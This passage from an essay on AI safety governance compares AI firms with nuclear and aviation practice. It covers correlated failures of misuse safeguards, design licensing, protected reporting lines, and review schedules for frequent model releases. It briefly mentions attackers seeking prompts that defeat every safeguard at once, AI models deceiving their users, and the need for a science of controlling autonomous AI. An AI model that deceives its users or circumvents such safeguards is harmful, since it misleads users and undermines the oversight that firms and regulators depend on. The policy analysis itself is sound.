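| Detailed procedures | Which actions are safe in each situation | Fair for stable tasks such as controlling access to model weights |
| Licensing of designs | Which features make a design safe | Poor for now |

Numerical risk limits are hard to apply without good knowledge of how a system can fail. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each safeguard fails. They can estimate how often an emergency generator fails to start because plants have tested generators for decades. The method can still go badly wrong if one event disables several safeguards. In 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

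Suppose an AI firm has three safeguards against misuse, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three (0.01³). But if one in ten of the attacks that beat the first safeguard also beats the other two, one attack in a thousand gets through. The estimate changes a thousandfold depending on whether failures are independent, which the firm may have no good way to check. Attackers also look for prompts that beat every safeguard at once, so past failure rates may not hold. If the firm's rule allowed one success in 100,000 attacks, managers who wanted to launch could meet that limit by assuming independence.

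Licensing has a similar problem. A regulator can approve a reactor design because engineers know how heat, pressure and radiation affect its materials. Nobody can yet tell from a large neural network's design that it will not deceive its users. Robinson seems to accept this, since The News International reports that he also wants a new science for keeping autonomous AI under control. Nuclear experience could help a firm organise that research, but the firm would still have to develop the science itself.

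Protected reporting, independent reporting lines, written answers and tracked repairs transfer more easily because they address how people behave. Engineers at a reactor and at an AI firm can both fear their boss, be overruled because of a deadline or forget a repair once the next project begins. A rule that a manager must answer a safety objection in writing works the same way whether the objection concerns a valve or a training run. These practices also help produce the knowledge that the other practices require. Pilots' reports reveal hazards that no procedure covers, and a log of repairs shows which safeguards keep failing.

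A reporting line can bring a worrying test result to someone with the authority to stop a launch, but that person still has to decide whether the result is bad enough. Without an agreed threshold, the decision may go to whoever argues best or has the most power. No one has run a trial showing that these practices make AI firms fix more of their problems. The case for starting with them is that they are cheap, fit what is known about why people stay silent, and would still be useful if current ideas about AI risk proved wrong.

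### Reviewing models that last only months

American nuclear reactors start with a 40-year licence, and many have permission to run for 20 more. The NRC inspects a plant's corrective action programme every three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major AI release about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer could release ten models between two inspections, and a review of the first model would be out of date long before the next one began.

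The comparison is less discouraging for reviews of the organisation, because governance findings stay valid for longer unless the firm reorganises. High-hazard industries also run checks on different timescales. Airlines review some procedures over years, while crews check an aircraft before every flight. But those crews check the same design each time, whereas an AI developer changes the design.

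When an aircraft design changes, regulators concentrate on what is new, and an AI firm could do the same when it updates a system. Suppose a full review has 120 checks and a team completes four a day, so the review takes 30 working days. If 80 of the checks cover things the update did not touch, such as access controls and logging, the team can finish the other 40 in ten days.

The 737 MAX shows how reusing safety evidence can fail. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well on the KC-46, a military tanker aircraft. But the version on the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. It is even harder to tell what has changed in an AI model, because further training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Auditors can reuse evidence about the systems around a model, but they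 therefore need to test the model's behaviour again.

Faster reviews could also tempt a firm to release more often. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, if a firm halved the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.5% per release but went from three releases a year to six, the yearly chance of at least one failure would stay at about 3%.

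AI firms choose how fast they release models, so reviews don't have to keep up with a fixed pace. A nuclear plant that has shut down over a safety problem has to wait for the regulator's permission to restart, even if each day costs its owner a great deal of money. An AI firm could likewise wait to launch a model until a proper review is finished, but its rivals might not wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in January 2025 that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A minimum review period for every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one would be a limited version of this.
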